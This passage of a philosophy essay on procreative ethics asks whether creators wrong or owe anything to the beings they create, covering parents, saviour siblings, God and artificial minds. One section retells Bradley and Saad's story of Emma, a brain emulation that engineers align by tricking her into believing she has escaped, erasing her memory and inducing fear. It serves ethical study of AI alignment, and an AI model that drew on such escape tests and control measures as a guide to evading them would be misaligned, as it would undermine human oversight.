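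A better reason to doubt that parents are like the donor is that the donor intruded on a decent life the islander already had, whereas a child has no earlier life for its parents to intrude on. If the donor's fault was to interfere with a man who was getting on well, parents don't share it. Shiffrin can reply that a child who doesn't exist lacks nothing, so the benefit meets no need. Both points seem correct, and one can agree with her about the gold without being sure what follows about babies.

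### Wanting the child to have a good life

David Wasserman also thinks that parents must answer for the hardships of the life they start. In a passage that Lecce and Magnusson quote, he writes that parents can point to the goods of that life only if part of their reason for having the child was to give it a life "good and rich enough to offset or outweigh those hardships". If they didn't have this aim, the child still has a complaint, even if its life turns out well and they correctly expected it to.

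Wasserman's condition allows mixed motives. The couple on the hill farm can want an heir and company in old age, provided they also want their daughter to have a good life. But it is hard to say what makes something part of a person's reason. I might refuse to buy a house with damp walls, yet dry walls aren't why I buy the one I choose. Many decent parents seem to think about their child's happiness in this way. They want a child, assume it will be happy, and would reconsider if they learned otherwise. Read strictly, the condition gives their children a complaint. If we relax it so that these parents meet it, a creator can meet it without aiming at the child's good at all, as long as he would have stopped had the child's prospects been bad.

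An intention to benefit someone isn't always a sufficient justification. The man in the plane dropped his gold to benefit the islanders, yet he still seems to owe something to the one he injured. But he could have dropped it on an empty beach, whereas parents can't create a child who will meet no hardship.

### Wanting a child who will have a harder life

Wasserman (2009), in *Harms to Future People and Procreative Intentions*, discusses creators who intend to make people who they believe can only have shorter or harder lives than others they might have made. He argues that this intention may deprive those people of a complaint they might otherwise have had. A creator who wants the disadvantaged person may then be less open to complaint than one who merely tolerates the disadvantage, which is the opposite of what anyone who accepts double effect would expect.

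Wasserman compares two couples who could avoid having a child with a mild cognitive impairment by waiting a year. One couple go ahead because the delay would cost them a lot of income. The other couple could wait without much sacrifice, but they are close to their own parents, who have similar impairments. This closeness has given them an affinity with people who have such impairments, and they expect to be devoted and skilful parents to a child who has one. Wasserman suspects that most people would criticise the first couple more strongly. The first couple's child can also see his impairment as the result of his parents' insensitivity to the frustrations they expected him to face, whereas the other child can't, because his impairment is part of the reason his parents wanted him. Wasserman admits that knowing this may be bittersweet for the child.

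Wasserman extends the idea to governments using Parfit's Risky Policy case. In it, a government chooses a convenient energy policy that leaves dangerous nuclear waste, and generations later the waste kills people in mid-life. Their lives were worth living, and they would not have existed under a safer policy. Wasserman thinks they have a complaint, because the government was indifferent to the hardships they would face.

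In Wasserman's own variation, American policymakers know that humanity will become sterile after its 299th generation unless they irradiate either Russia or the United States. Irradiating Russia would produce a last generation of Russians who live out normal lifespans, while irradiating the United States would produce a last generation of Americans who die in a nuclear disaster in mid-life. The policymakers choose the United States because they want the last people to be Americans. We can fairly call the policymakers chauvinists, but the last Americans owe their existence to that chauvinism, and Wasserman doesn't think they can complain about their early deaths.

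He then changes the case so that the policymakers can get their last generation of Americans only by irradiating Russia, which will kill the 299th generation of Russians in mid-life. Those particular Russians would not have existed without the radiation, and the total years of life added are the same as before. Yet the Russians seem to have a substantial complaint. Wasserman attributes the difference to intention, since the policymakers wanted the Americans to exist, whereas these Russians came into existence as a side effect.

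According to Wasserman, a creator's intention can help justify creating people who will bear hardship only if the creator chooses them for some characteristic that we can identify independently, such as being American. It isn't enough that they differ from whoever would otherwise have existed. He imagines officials who, on their lawyers' advice, choose whichever risky policy is most certain to replace the whole future population, so that no victim could have existed under the safe policy. These officials intend different people to exist, but the victims still have a complaint.

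Wasserman also admits that a complaint can fail without any such intention. If officials let nuclear waste build up for their own comfort, and the waste happens to keep people fertile for one more generation before it kills them, that generation seems to have no complaint, although nobody meant to create it. He thinks this is because the policy did good overall and someone could have adopted it for those people's sake.

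These cases are so remote that it is hard to trust one's reactions to them. A more familiar case better tests whether an intention can remove a grievance about a burden. In another of Parfit's examples, Ruth will pass on a fatal disease to any son but not to a daughter. She has no preference about her child's sex and has a son anyway. In Wasserman's version, she wants a son so much that she screens her embryos to get one. Both boys have the same disease and worthwhile lives. Wasserman thinks the boy she chose has no complaint, but the other boy may have one, perhaps a weak one, because his mother's indifference makes the disease seem gratuitous.

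But the disease is no easier to bear for the boy whose mother wanted a son. The other boy's only further complaint against Ruth can be that she didn't care whether she had a child with the disease, so his complaint seems to be about her indifference. Choosing a son meant only that Ruth wasn't indifferent in this way, and didn't cancel a grievance about the disease. This makes Wasserman's claim more modest and easier to accept, though it wouldn't satisfy Shiffrin, who can say that both boys have a grievance about the disease itself.

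It also suggests that the intention matters only when it comes with some concern for the person. A father might select an embryo with a painful condition because he enjoys having somebody depend on him. Wasserman holds that children whose parents want them for the harmful state itself have no special standing to complain if their lives are worth living, even if the parents' desire is morally deformed. Yet this child seems to have more to resent than the child of the couple who kept their income. The couple who wanted a child like their own parents also wanted him to enjoy his life, which is probably why we sympathise with them.

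Wasserman concedes that the immunity he describes may still seem mysterious. Parents may favour their existing children because they already have a relationship with them, but a couple choosing what kind of child to have can't appeal to a relationship that hasn't begun. He compares such couples with people who adopt. He thinks that if adopters may choose among children, it is because they are choosing someone for a uniquely intimate relationship and needn't take the child they could help most. This may explain why the choice is permissible, but it doesn't obviously explain why the person chosen can't complain about a hardship.

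### Saviour siblings

Wasserman's claim covers only hardships that the created person could not have existed without. This limit matters for a saviour sibling, a child conceived to donate tissue to a sick brother or sister. Lecce and Magnusson imagine a couple, Alan and Brenda, whose son Charlie is dying of leukaemia. He needs a bone marrow transplant and may later need a kidney. Nobody has found a compatible donor, so the couple consider using in vitro fertilisation and testing the embryos for a healthy match. It is hard to think of a better purpose than saving Charlie. But the new child would undergo one or more operations that it doesn't need and can't consent to, some of which may be painful or carry long-term risks.

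Lecce and Magnusson find it unclear whether Alan and Brenda meet Wasserman's condition. The couple can want a donor and also want the child for its own sake. Lecce and Magnusson quote John Robertson, who expected families in most such cases to love the child "regardless of tissue status and success of the transplant". But if the couple had not planned to have more children, they decided to have this one because of Charlie's illness, not because they already wanted a relationship with another child. Lecce and Magnusson think this may weaken the couple's justification.

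It isn't obvious that it should. Couples who thought their family was complete change their minds because they have moved to a bigger house, or because their first child seems lonely. Those reasons explain why they reconsidered, but not everything they want from the new child. We would learn more from how Alan and Brenda would feel if Charlie recovered while Brenda was pregnant. If they would still be glad of the baby, they want more than a source of marrow. If they would feel that the pregnancy had lost its point, they probably don't meet Wasserman's condition, however kind they are to the child later.

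Robertson's remark is a prediction about how families behave, and the best test of it would be families in which the transplant failed. Even if he is right, love largely answers Kavka's objection to creating someone *only* as a means, but it doesn't show that Alan and Brenda may take a kidney. They could have the child, confirm that it matches, and leave its kidneys alone. The child could therefore have existed without the operation, and can complain about it just as any other child could.

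The parents' plan to use the child as a donor doesn't justify the operation, even if they would never have had the child otherwise. The yacht couple wouldn't have had their son without their contract either, and that didn't give them the right to hand him over. The operation needs the same justification as it would if the donor were an older sister whom Alan and Brenda had for no special reason. Taking bone marrow may well be justified, since a family can ask a limited sacrifice of one child to save another, and the donor has something to gain from having a brother. A kidney is much more to take from somebody too young to refuse. The parents' love may even make their decision harder to trust, since they are deciding for the donor while desperate to save Charlie.

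Lecce and Magnusson note that accepting the use of one child for another in this case could also make it easier to accept where the risks are greater, even within a single family. Parents who agreed to the marrow transplant and saw it work may find it very difficult to say no when Charlie needs a kidney.

### Emma

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a creator with a much larger purpose. In their story, set in 2080, a non-profit company called OpenMind builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. The company wants emulations to solve humanity's most pressing problems, and its insiders sincerely believe emulations could end wage labour and greatly extend human life. By the time Emma is released, there is strong evidence that she is conscious, and her mental abilities match or exceed those of a normal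 adult.

Before then, OpenMind has to make her useful and safe. She goes through the equivalent of about a million years in states like dreaming or psychosis before she can think coherently. The engineers then trick her into believing she has escaped, erase her memory when she makes choices they dislike, and induce stress or fear until she stops having unwanted thoughts. One stage takes the engineers just under two years but lasts about ten million years for her. Bradley and Saad use the story to show how many wrongs the makers of an emulation would have to avoid, though they don't predict that a typical emulation would go through all this.

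They count ten, beginning with the creation of Emma itself, and list six features that distinguish her creation from many cases of human procreation. One plainly concerns purpose. OpenMind creates Emma for instrumental reasons and doesn't plan to love her or promote her happiness for her own sake. Three others concern harm. OpenMind can foresee that it will harm her and that the harms won't be primarily for her benefit. Because her training lasts so long, these harms dwarf those in a typical human life. OpenMind may also have to create and destroy many others to produce one Emma with acceptable goals.

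The last two features concern whether the creator has a claim to create at all. Having and raising children is an important part of many good human lives, but OpenMind is a company and has no welfare of its own for Emma to improve. OpenMind also can't appeal to personal freedom as parents can, because Emma would be a danger to humanity, and guarding against that danger would mean restricting her own freedom to procreate.

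Bradley and Saad rely on the six features together and don't say how much each contributes. We can get some idea by changing the story. If the engineers adored Emma and sincerely wanted her to be happy, but put her through the same training, creating her would still look wrong. If instead the company wanted only her labour, but could produce her without any distress and treated her well afterwards, it would be much less clear that it had wronged her. The company would still violate Kavka's rule, and under Wasserman's condition it couldn't justify any hardship in her life. But most of the horror of the original story would be gone, which suggests that the foreseen harms matter more here than the purpose.

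The point about the company's welfare seems weak on its own. Alan and Brenda want a donor more for Charlie's sake than for their own, and the people whose lives OpenMind hopes to extend have a welfare even if OpenMind doesn't. The danger to humanity is a serious reason not to create Emma, but it gives grounds for complaint to humanity rather than to Emma.

OpenMind could argue that Emma's life is good on balance and that, given the need for safety testing, the realistic alternative was never to have created her. It could also give her a great deal of pleasure to make up for her suffering. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for this, since many people prefer cheaper meat to meat from cows that had happy lives. They also quote Eric Schwitzgebel's remark that he can't justify punching a colleague in the nose by pointing out that he once supported her pay rise. Nor does giving pleasure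 to a later Emma compensate the earlier Emmas whom OpenMind deleted.

The colleague, however, could have had her pay rise without the punch. It is less clear whether Emma could have existed without her ordeal, and the answer may differ from one stage to the next. Bradley and Saad think there may be no feasible way to give her useful abilities without millions of years in strange and possibly painful states. If so, those harms are like an inherited disease, and the non-identity problem arises for them. The deception and the induced fear come later, when Emma already exists and OpenMind could treat her better. For these harms, the company's "realistic alternative" only describes what it was willing to do. That doesn't justify them, just as a father couldn't justify beating his son by saying, truthfully, that he would never have had him if he hadn't been free to beat him.

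OpenMind could also appeal to the good of everyone else, arguing that less ethical rivals would otherwise win the race, that unsafe emulations could disempower humanity, or that delay would do civilisation more harm than Emma suffers. Bradley and Saad reply that people have often committed atrocities against outsiders to benefit their own group, and that we normally set an extremely high bar for harming some individuals for the possible benefit of others. They add that the appeal to rivals is self-fulfilling, because every company that acts on it gives the others more reason to hurry. As the front runner, OpenMind also has a special burden not to contribute to such a race. Bradley and Saad don't rule out every possible justification.

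The appeal to safety has a further weakness. Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind can hardly claim self-defence for destroying Emma, because it knowingly created the danger she poses. Similarly, the danger may be a reason to test Emma once she exists, but it can't be a reason to have created her. Charlie, by contrast, already had leukaemia when his parents began to think about another child.

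## Does a creator owe the being anything simply because it caused it to exist?

In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel *Frankenstein*, Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life largely out of curiosity and ambition, finds it hideous and runs away. When the creature catches up with him in the Alps, it tells him, without asking about his motives, to "perform thy part, the which thou owest me", and says that it ought to have been his Adam.

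Frankenstein's creature has read *Paradise Lost*, where Adam makes a similar complaint to God after the Fall. Shelley put Adam's words on her title page: "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay / To mould me man?" But Adam soon rejects his own complaint. He imagines having a disobedient son who says he never asked to be born, and decides he wouldn't accept that excuse. He adds that a son is born by natural necessity, whereas God chose to make Adam, and he thinks this strengthens God's right to set the terms. The creature thinks Frankenstein owes it something because he chose to make it. Near the end of the novel, Frankenstein partly agrees. He says he was "bound towards him to assure, as far as was in my power, his happiness", although he thinks his duties to humanity came first.

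A duty that comes simply from having created a being would be a special obligation, one we owe to a particular being because of our relation to it, beyond what we owe to strangers. If Frankenstein has this obligation just because he made the creature, he has it whether he did so for science, fame or money.

### Without the child's consent

Immanuel Kant defended a duty of this kind in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He argued that parents bring a person into the world on their own initiative and without that person's consent, and that this obliges them to "make the child content with his condition so far as they can". He added that they may not abandon the child to chance, and may not destroy it as if they had manufactured or owned it, because nobody can manufacture a being with freedom. Kant doesn't mention why the parents wanted a child. On his account, the couple on the hill farm and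 the couple with the yacht would owe their children the same thing, though only one couple means to provide it.

Kant infers, with little argument, that parents have obligations to their child because they brought it into existence without its consent. But lack of consent alone can't create an obligation. A man who plants a cherry tree without asking the neighbours whose view it improves owes them nothing for it.

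According to *Kant's Justification of Parental Duties* (2016), the missing element is guilt. On this reading, Kant's duty is an ad hoc attempt to compensate a person for having brought her into existence and so created her need for happiness. The article argues that Kant's remarks could be developed into a case against having children at all, but that his account of purposes in nature avoids this conclusion. Guilt is an awkward basis for parental duty, because if having a child is an injury that requires compensation, the obvious advice is not to have children.

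Porter (2014), in *Why and How to Prefer a Causal Account of Parenthood*, finds a different idea in Kant, that of choosing on someone else's behalf. For example, Susan and a friend are in a restaurant with a train to catch, and Susan steps away to take an urgent call just before the waiter arrives. She won't eat unless her friend orders for her. Ordering for Susan does her no injury, but it is permissible only if her friend tries to choose well, which rules out the lobster if Susan is allergic to shellfish. Porter thinks that people who create a child also choose for it that it will exist, and must therefore do their best to make this a good choice. They have to keep trying for years, even though a bad society can spoil the child's life, just as a bad cook can spoil Susan's meal.

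The comparison with ordering for a friend supports a duty to choose well for the being better than it supports a permission to create it. Susan's friend may order without asking because Susan would otherwise go hungry, whereas, as Shiffrin stressed, nobody is harmed by never existing. But someone who orders for a friend with a weaker excuse surely has at least as much reason to order well. So the duty could hold even if Shiffrin is right that having children needs more defence than people usually give it.

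### Cause or agreement?

Jamie Lindemann Nelson, Jeffrey Blustein and David Archard have defended causal accounts of parental obligation, on which people owe something to a child because they caused it to exist. Palacios-González (2017), in *Does egg donation for mitochondrial replacement techniques generate parental responsibilities?*, quotes an early version from Henry Sidgwick, who argued that a parent who brought a baby into its helpless condition and then neglected it would indirectly cause its suffering and death. Much of the appeal of causal accounts is that they apply even to parents who want nothing to do with the child.

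On the rival voluntarist account, nobody has a parent's duties without having accepted them. The philosopher Elizabeth Brake, whose case Porter sets out in order to answer, argues that obligations limit our liberty, and that we can lose liberty only by choosing to or by doing wrong. Parents who never accepted those duties could therefore owe the child something only if causing it to exist were a wrong that calls for compensation. Not every harm does, since I probably owe you something if I damage your car but not if I hurt your feelings. Brake grants, for the sake of argument, that making someone needy is a harm that calls for compensation, and that children have a right to a reasonable assurance of a minimally decent life. Even so, parents could compensate the child by helping it to meet its own needs and giving it a chance of a decent life. That is less than most of us think they owe, which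 includes love, warmth and many years of close attention.

Brake also notes that societies disagree about who counts as a parent. In some matrilineal societies, a mother and her brother bring up her child, and the man who fathered it is about as involved in its life as a sperm donor is elsewhere. Causation alone therefore seems unlikely to determine who counts as a parent in every society.

Voluntarists face the objection that their view lets fathers avoid parental obligations. Brake understands acceptance broadly, so a woman who continues a pregnancy, buys baby clothes and takes the infant home has accepted the role of parent even if she never explicitly decided to. A man who does nothing of this kind has not accepted the role. Brake thinks we can still criticise him, because he may have harmed the mother and because everybody has a general duty to rescue a child in danger. There may also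 be good reasons of social justice for the law to make him pay child support.

Porter replies that this assigns responsibility to the wrong person. A nurse on the maternity ward is better placed to rescue a newborn than its absent father, yet nobody expects the nurse to support it until it grows up. If the aim is only to help single mothers, the state could tax every adult man or make the mother's brother pay. The father is the natural choice because he caused there to be a child who needs support. Porter also doubts that we can lose liberty only by choice or wrongdoing, since we never chose our duties to our parents or neighbours. Brake suggests that family duties of this sort may be duties of virtue, which nobody has a right to demand of us. That may be true of visiting one's mother, but it doesn't adequately explain the duty to support a baby.

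The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on parenthood gives another case against basing parenthood on what people intend. A couple conceive by accident and plan to give the baby up for adoption, but change their minds fifteen minutes after the birth. It is very hard to believe that during those fifteen minutes they were no more the baby's parents than anyone else was.

Causal theorists still have to answer Brake's point about love. Archard does so by dividing the duty in two. People who cause a child to exist must ensure that *someone* acts as its parent, but whoever takes up that role does the daily work of parenting. What the role involves can then differ between societies. Porter accepts the division but thinks it leaves some children without a parent. If a father does his best to find a home for his child, and no one, himself included, is willing to take the child, he has done all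 that Archard requires. Porter therefore holds that a "maker", meaning anyone who causes a child to exist, also has a duty to become its parent. Other considerations can override this duty, and somebody else's willingness to raise the child is usually enough, but if there is nobody else, the maker must do it.

### Contraceptives, donors and clinics

One defence of abortion holds that a woman who becomes pregnant despite using contraception properly isn't morally responsible for the fetus. Brake, in *procreative ethics*, asks whether the same reasoning applies to a man who fathers a child despite his precautions. If a person has parental duties only by accepting them, he has none unless he takes them on later, since using a condom is a fairly clear way of declining them.

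Giuliana Fuscaldo's version of the causal account leads to the opposite conclusion. As Palacios-González explains it, she holds people responsible for a child if its birth was a reasonably foreseeable result of something they did freely. Adults know that contraceptives sometimes fail, so precautions make a birth less likely but still foreseeable. A careful man can therefore owe the child something without having done anything wrong, though this may seem hard on him. If one of them has to bear the consequences of the accident, there is more reason for it to be him, since the child had even less to do with it.

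Voluntarists can easily explain why sperm and egg donors have no parental responsibility, because donors agree only to give their cells away. On Fuscaldo's test, however, a donor who understands what the donation is for is responsible for the child. Palacios-González argues that this applies even to a woman who donates an egg for mitochondrial replacement, in which doctors move the intending mother's chromosomes into the donor's egg to prevent an inherited disease. The donor provides less than one per cent of the child's DNA, but with a different donor, a different child would have been born.

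Some philosophers conclude that donors take their responsibilities too lightly. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports, think donors may transfer those responsibilities, especially where somebody has screened the recipients. On Porter's view, the donor is a maker, but the recipients have a much stronger duty, which normally takes precedence. The donor need do nothing if the recipients look after the child, but if nobody does, the child has a claim against the donor. Many donors would be alarmed to learn that such a claim could arise ten years later, though a child with nobody to look after it has more reason for alarm.

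Causing a being to exist can't be enough on its own to create an obligation to it. Palacios-González describes a man who gives a semen sample for a sperm count. A laboratory technician mistakenly uses the sample to produce an embryo. The resulting child wouldn't exist without the man's sample, but Fuscaldo's test sensibly exempts him because a reasonable person wouldn't expect a sperm count to lead to a birth.

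Fertility clinics are a harder case for Fuscaldo's test, which makes people responsible for a child if they acted freely and could foresee it. The technician who joins the egg and sperm acts freely and hopes for a child. Fuscaldo says that nobody is suggesting that scientists and clinicians have duties to all the children they help to bring about. Palacios-González answers that her test implies exactly this, and has worse implications too. In his example, a couple miss the only bus to a hotel and tell the driver that they hope to conceive a child there that night. She kindly drives them there in her own time. Under the test, she is also responsible for the child, because she acted freely and could foresee it.

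He makes the same objection to Porter, who borrows a definition of causes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. On this definition, a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result, even if another set would also have produced it. The driver's trip seems to qualify as a cause. Porter accepts that technicians may be makers, while Palacios-González suggests that technicians and drivers could transfer or delegate their responsibilities to the parents.

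Delegation seems a reasonable account of the clinic's case. Everyone there understands who will bring up the child, and a clinic that knowingly made embryos for people who meant to neglect them would deserve serious blame. It is a strange account of the driver's case, because she never seems to have had a responsibility to delegate. She only gave two adults a lift, and what they did at the hotel was up to them. We could say that people owe more the more directly their own actions bring a child into existence. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that causal theorists may end up tailoring their notion of causation to fit the parents they already have in mind. It also notes that those who look for a theory of agency instead are led back towards accounts based on intention.

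None of this matters much when one person does everything. Palacios-González imagines a researcher who makes sperm and eggs from matter that never came from a human being, produces an embryo and bears the child herself. The child has no genetic parents, but it would be absurd to say that nobody is responsible for it. The researcher is in roughly Frankenstein's position, and having agreed only to an experiment would be a poor defence.

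### A creator God

Mark Murphy, in *God's Own Ethics* (2017), denies that God acquires any new duty by creating, even though a God who created the world alone would have no donor or technician to share the responsibility with. By God he means the "Anselmian being", named after Anselm of Canterbury, who conceived of God as a being so great that nothing greater is possible. Murphy agrees that such a being has decisive reason never to intend evil for its creatures. But he thinks it has this reason before it creates anything, much as we have reason not to intend evil towards people we have never met. In his view, creating them adds no requirement to promote their good.

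Murphy contrasts creating with promising, a social practice whose rules determine what the person who promises must do next. In creation, "the only thing that happens" is that one thing causes another. God and creature also aren't equals, as parents and children are by virtue of their common humanity. Murphy also compares God with an artist. A fine painting may deserve a certain response from everybody, but the painter doesn't have to value it more than other people do. Some artists treat their own work as special and others think less of it than of their rivals' work, and neither attitude seems mistaken to Murphy.

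Satta, in *Is There a Duty-Generating Special Relationship of Creator to Creature?*, replies that paintings are a poor analogy because they are neither sentient nor rational. He also finds it unclear why equality should matter. That doubt seems right, since a woman who takes home a puppy isn't its equal but still owes it a good deal.

For his positive argument, Satta asks you to imagine that you have taken a job as Game Master. You run a secret, enclosed world and fill it with strangers, who have no say in the matter and must live there for several years. By default, the Game contains many hardships. Some may build character, but many do nobody any good, and you could remove them with almost no effort. You will never meet the players, and your pay is the same whatever you do.

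Satta thinks you must not fill these people's lives with pointless hardship, and Murphy could accept that. But Satta thinks you also owe them enough good to make those years worthwhile for them, because you put them there. If they had applied for a place, knowing the risks, you might not owe them this.

He derives from the case what he calls the Welfare Promotion Principle. It requires someone to promote the welfare of a sentient or rational being if they voluntarily placed that being in wholly new circumstances without its consent and can promote its welfare at virtually no sacrifice to themselves. Anyone who chooses to create such a being meets the first condition, and an omnipotent creator also meets the second.

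One difference between the Game and creation is that the players already had lives, which you interrupted. Shiffrin's donor faced a similar objection when his gold hit the islander. Satta therefore revises the story so that you are a powerful immortal who has never met a human being. Instead of kidnapping anyone, you pick prototypes from a catalogue, and engineers turn them into living adults. Your predecessor left the Game with settings that give most people agonising diseases and send tornadoes to flatten whatever they build. You didn't choose these settings, so you don't intend the harm, and nobody had an earlier life to interrupt. It still seems clear that you ought to change the settings.

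It is less clear that having created anybody is the reason you ought to stop the tornadoes. Suppose a visiting electrician finds the control panel and could stop them by pressing a button. She should certainly press it, even though she put nobody in the Game. Practically everyone has a duty to prevent agony when they can do so without sacrificing anything.

To find out whether the creator has a *special* obligation, we have to consider cases where helping is more of a burden. Satta considers a version in which doing enough for all the players would put you through years of extreme agony, and he thinks you would then arguably have no duty to do it. He doesn't say how great a burden would release you, because helping is no burden to an omnipotent being. But the informative cases lie between these extremes. If repairing the settings would take every weekend for a year, it seems fairly clear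 that the Game Master must give up his weekends and much less clear that the electrician must give up hers. This judgment supports Satta's conclusion, though it doesn't follow from his principle, which covers only help that requires virtually no sacrifice. He describes the principle as weak and thinks stronger ones are probably true.

Murphy can also resist because he denies that God is bound by the kind of morality that treats every setback to a creature's welfare as something to prevent, and that creatures have value in themselves, apart from their relations to other things. If he is right, what a human being or a powerful immortal ought to do may tell us very little about God. Satta doesn't claim to refute these views. Murphy had said there was no good argument for a creator's special duty, and Satta wants to show that there is one. He succeeds for anyone who thinks God's goodness is at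 all like ours.

He is less successful with the objection that duties to creatures would limit God's sovereignty. He answers that God would be limiting himself, as God does when making a promise. That may settle the worry about sovereignty, but Murphy's original point was that creating isn't like promising.

### Makers of artificial minds

Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if people made an artificial mind with human-like reasoning and feelings, they would owe it more than they owe a human stranger. They are answering the suggestion that such a being would have no grounds for complaint if its maker later got rid of it, because it owes its maker its existence. They think the obligation falls mainly on the maker, who enters a social relationship with the being by intentionally creating it and so takes on responsibility for its welfare. They assume this without arguing for it, and Murphy denies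 it.

Another reason Schwitzgebel and Garza give is that the maker would probably control what the being is like. Parents can't choose how cheerful their baby will be, but a maker might set an artificial mind's default level of happiness, or make it more or less likely to find friends and meaningful work. If the being lived in a simulated world, whoever ran that world could send disasters, raise the dead and return the world to an earlier saved point. Schwitzgebel and Garza think this person would literally be a god to the inhabitants, and would probably have a god's obligation to prevent their needless suffering.

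They consider three familiar relationships as models for a creator's duties. An employer's duties to an employee seem too weak in most cases. A parent's duties come closest where the being couldn't survive without support and its maker shapes it as it grows, though the being, unlike a baby, might have mature judgement from the start. A god's duties may fit best where the maker has profound control over both the being and its surroundings.

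The appeal to control is most convincing once the being exists. If the being is miserable and its owner could relieve the misery by changing a setting but doesn't, it has an ordinary complaint against the owner. But choosing a different setting before the being existed might have produced a different being, just as waiting three months would have given Marie a different daughter. That depends on how much a mind can vary and still be the same mind, and we have even less idea how to decide this for artificial minds than for people.

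Schwitzgebel and Garza also extend the duty to people who buy and launch such a being, or who adopt it from someone else. An adopter didn't cause the being to exist, so at least some of these duties come from taking charge of it, as Brake would expect. A maker who keeps control of the being would owe it something both for causing it to exist and for taking charge of it.

### How much does a creator owe?

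Satta asks the least of creators. Under his principle, a creator must provide circumstances in which the creature's life will be worth living, unless the creature's own free choices make it otherwise. He uses this limit to answer a worry about a ruler who rescues an unconscious stranger from a shipwreck and brings him home. The ruler has put the man in new circumstances without his consent, but he doesn't have to find him a job or a house if the man's life there would be worth living without them. The stranger can also release the ruler from his obligation by declining help.

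Even this modest standard rules out some acts of creation. In a story by Ursula K. Le Guin, the happiness of the city of Omelas depends on the perpetual misery of one child. Satta thinks a creator who could make flourishing beings only on such terms should make none, however many would flourish. He would allow the arrangement if the only harm required were a papercut. For readers who disagree about Omelas, he offers a version of the principle that applies only where neglecting a creature's welfare isn't necessary for other great goods.

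But a life worth living is very little to ask of a creator who could easily give more, since even Kavka's slave had one. In the original Game, the players presumably compare their years inside with the good lives they left, so making those years worth their while could take a lot. Created beings have no earlier life to compare with, so the standard is lower for them through no fault of their own. Satta himself is drawn to a stronger duty for an omnipotent and omniscient creator, who would have to make its creatures' lives worth living whatever they chose.

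Kant and Porter ask creators to do what they can. Taken literally, this would leave a mother no time for a job or a second child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on parenthood more plausibly describes a limited obligation for parents to organise their lives around the child's welfare. Kant's standard may also be too weak for some creators. A maker who could design an artificial mind to be content with anything could fulfil a duty to make it content through design alone, and then neglect it.

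Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest a minimum in between, that a maker must at least send the being out "with a fair shot of leading a satisfactory existence". Onora O'Neill's view of the right to have children points to a similar level, since she thinks the right requires an intention to bring the child up so that its life is at least normal for its society. A fair start is more than Kavka's couple gave their son, and most parents can provide it without giving up everything else. The requirement is vague, and what counts as normal in a poor society may be a low standard, but it still seems the best minimum of the three.

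What a creator owes above that minimum should depend on how hard it is for the creator to provide, as it does in the Game. A mother who has given her son a fair start hasn't failed him if she can't afford piano lessons, but a rich father who won't buy his son glasses has, even if the boy's life is well worth living. A creator for whom nothing is difficult would owe the most, far more than Satta's principle requires.

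A creator also can't owe some things, even if it could provide them. Frankenstein's creature asks him to make it a companion, and the creature is probably right that it can't be content without one. Frankenstein starts making her but destroys her unfinished body, mostly because he fears what the pair and their children might do. He also reflects that she might refuse to keep a bargain he and the creature made before she existed. She would have been in much the same position as Charlie's donor, and she could have made her own demands of Frankenstein.

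## Can later treatment change whether the creation was right?

If a creator owes a being a fair start, failing to provide it is wrong in itself. People often go further and say that anyone who was going to treat a child like that should never have had it. To see whether this follows, suppose the couple on the hill farm haven't yet decided whether to have a daughter. If they have her, they can look after her properly, or they can feed her and send her to school but otherwise leave her to herself, so that her inhaler runs out and nobody sits up with her when she can't breathe. Even then, her life would be worth living, though only just. The welfare numbers in this table are invented, and zero stands for a life whose good and bad exactly balance.

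| What the couple do | Their daughter's welfare over her life | How much better off they could have made her |
|---|---|---|
| Have no child | None, because she never exists | Does not apply |
| Have a daughter and care for her | 80 | 0 |
| Have a daughter and neglect her | 10 | 70 |

Most people think the couple may stay childless, or have a daughter and care for her, but would condemn them for having a daughter and neglecting her. The neglected girl has an obvious complaint, because her welfare would have been 80 if her parents had cared for her. Yet nobody is worse off than if the couple had stayed childless, since the girl has a life worth living and her parents have their heir. If the couple may stay childless, it is puzzling how having a daughter and neglecting her can be wrong when it is worse for nobody than staying childless.

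### Worse for nobody

Joe Horton uses a very similar case to argue against the principle behind this puzzle. According to Thornley's *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, Horton considers a choice between creating no one, creating a person with a welfare of 1, and creating the same person with a welfare of 100. Under the principle, if one act is permissible, then any act that is better for some people and worse for no one is permissible too. Horton thinks it is permissible to create no one and wrong to create the person at 1, so he rejects the principle.

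Thornley replies that the principle has this result only if living a good life is better for a person than never existing. Anyone who accepts that will find it hard to explain why people may stay childless when a happy child would benefit from existing and be little burden to them. Horton has since offered a version of the principle that doesn't treat existence as a benefit and covers only acts that are worse for no one and violate no moral constraint. This version doesn't clear the farm couple, because neglecting one's daughter surely violates a moral constraint. But that leaves open whether they were wrong to have her or only to neglect her.

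On Horton's own theory, a person can complain about an act if she exists, hasn't consented to it, and would have fared better under some alternative. Further conditions prevent her from demanding a small gain for herself that would mean a large loss for others. The neglected girl can complain because her parents could have cared for her. If they were so ill that 10 was the best any child of theirs could expect, she might have exactly the same life but no complaint. That seems right, and it explains why we judge parents who are unable to give their child a better life so differently from parents who choose not to.

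But almost anyone could make a complaint of this kind, because almost anyone's upbringing could have been slightly better. A rule against causing such complaints can even forbid people to have happy children. Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, shows this with a case adapted from Jacob Ross, which we can imagine as a family. A couple have a daughter, Anne, and might have a son, Bob. Without a brother, Anne will have a welfare level of 1. With one, she and Bob can both be at 10. The parents could also raise Bob to 1,000, but only by reducing Anne to −2,000. Suppose the parents must minimise total harm, measured as how far each person who ends up existing falls short of the best life open to them. Then having no son does 9 units of harm, having Bob with both children at 10 does 990, and ruining Anne's life does 2,010. The rule therefore requires the parents not to have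 Bob, although he and Anne could both have had good lives.

Horton's theory avoids this result. But Campbell offers a proof that any theory counting such choices as wrong only if they result in harm has a serious problem. It either faces a worse version of Bob's case, allows people to create miserable lives when they could have created good ones, allows unlimited harm, or sometimes leaves a person with no permissible option. Campbell deliberately sets aside special obligations. These matter a great deal in the farm couple's case, because a father who leaves his daughter gasping for breath has done something worse than fail to give her the best life available.

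### All or nothing

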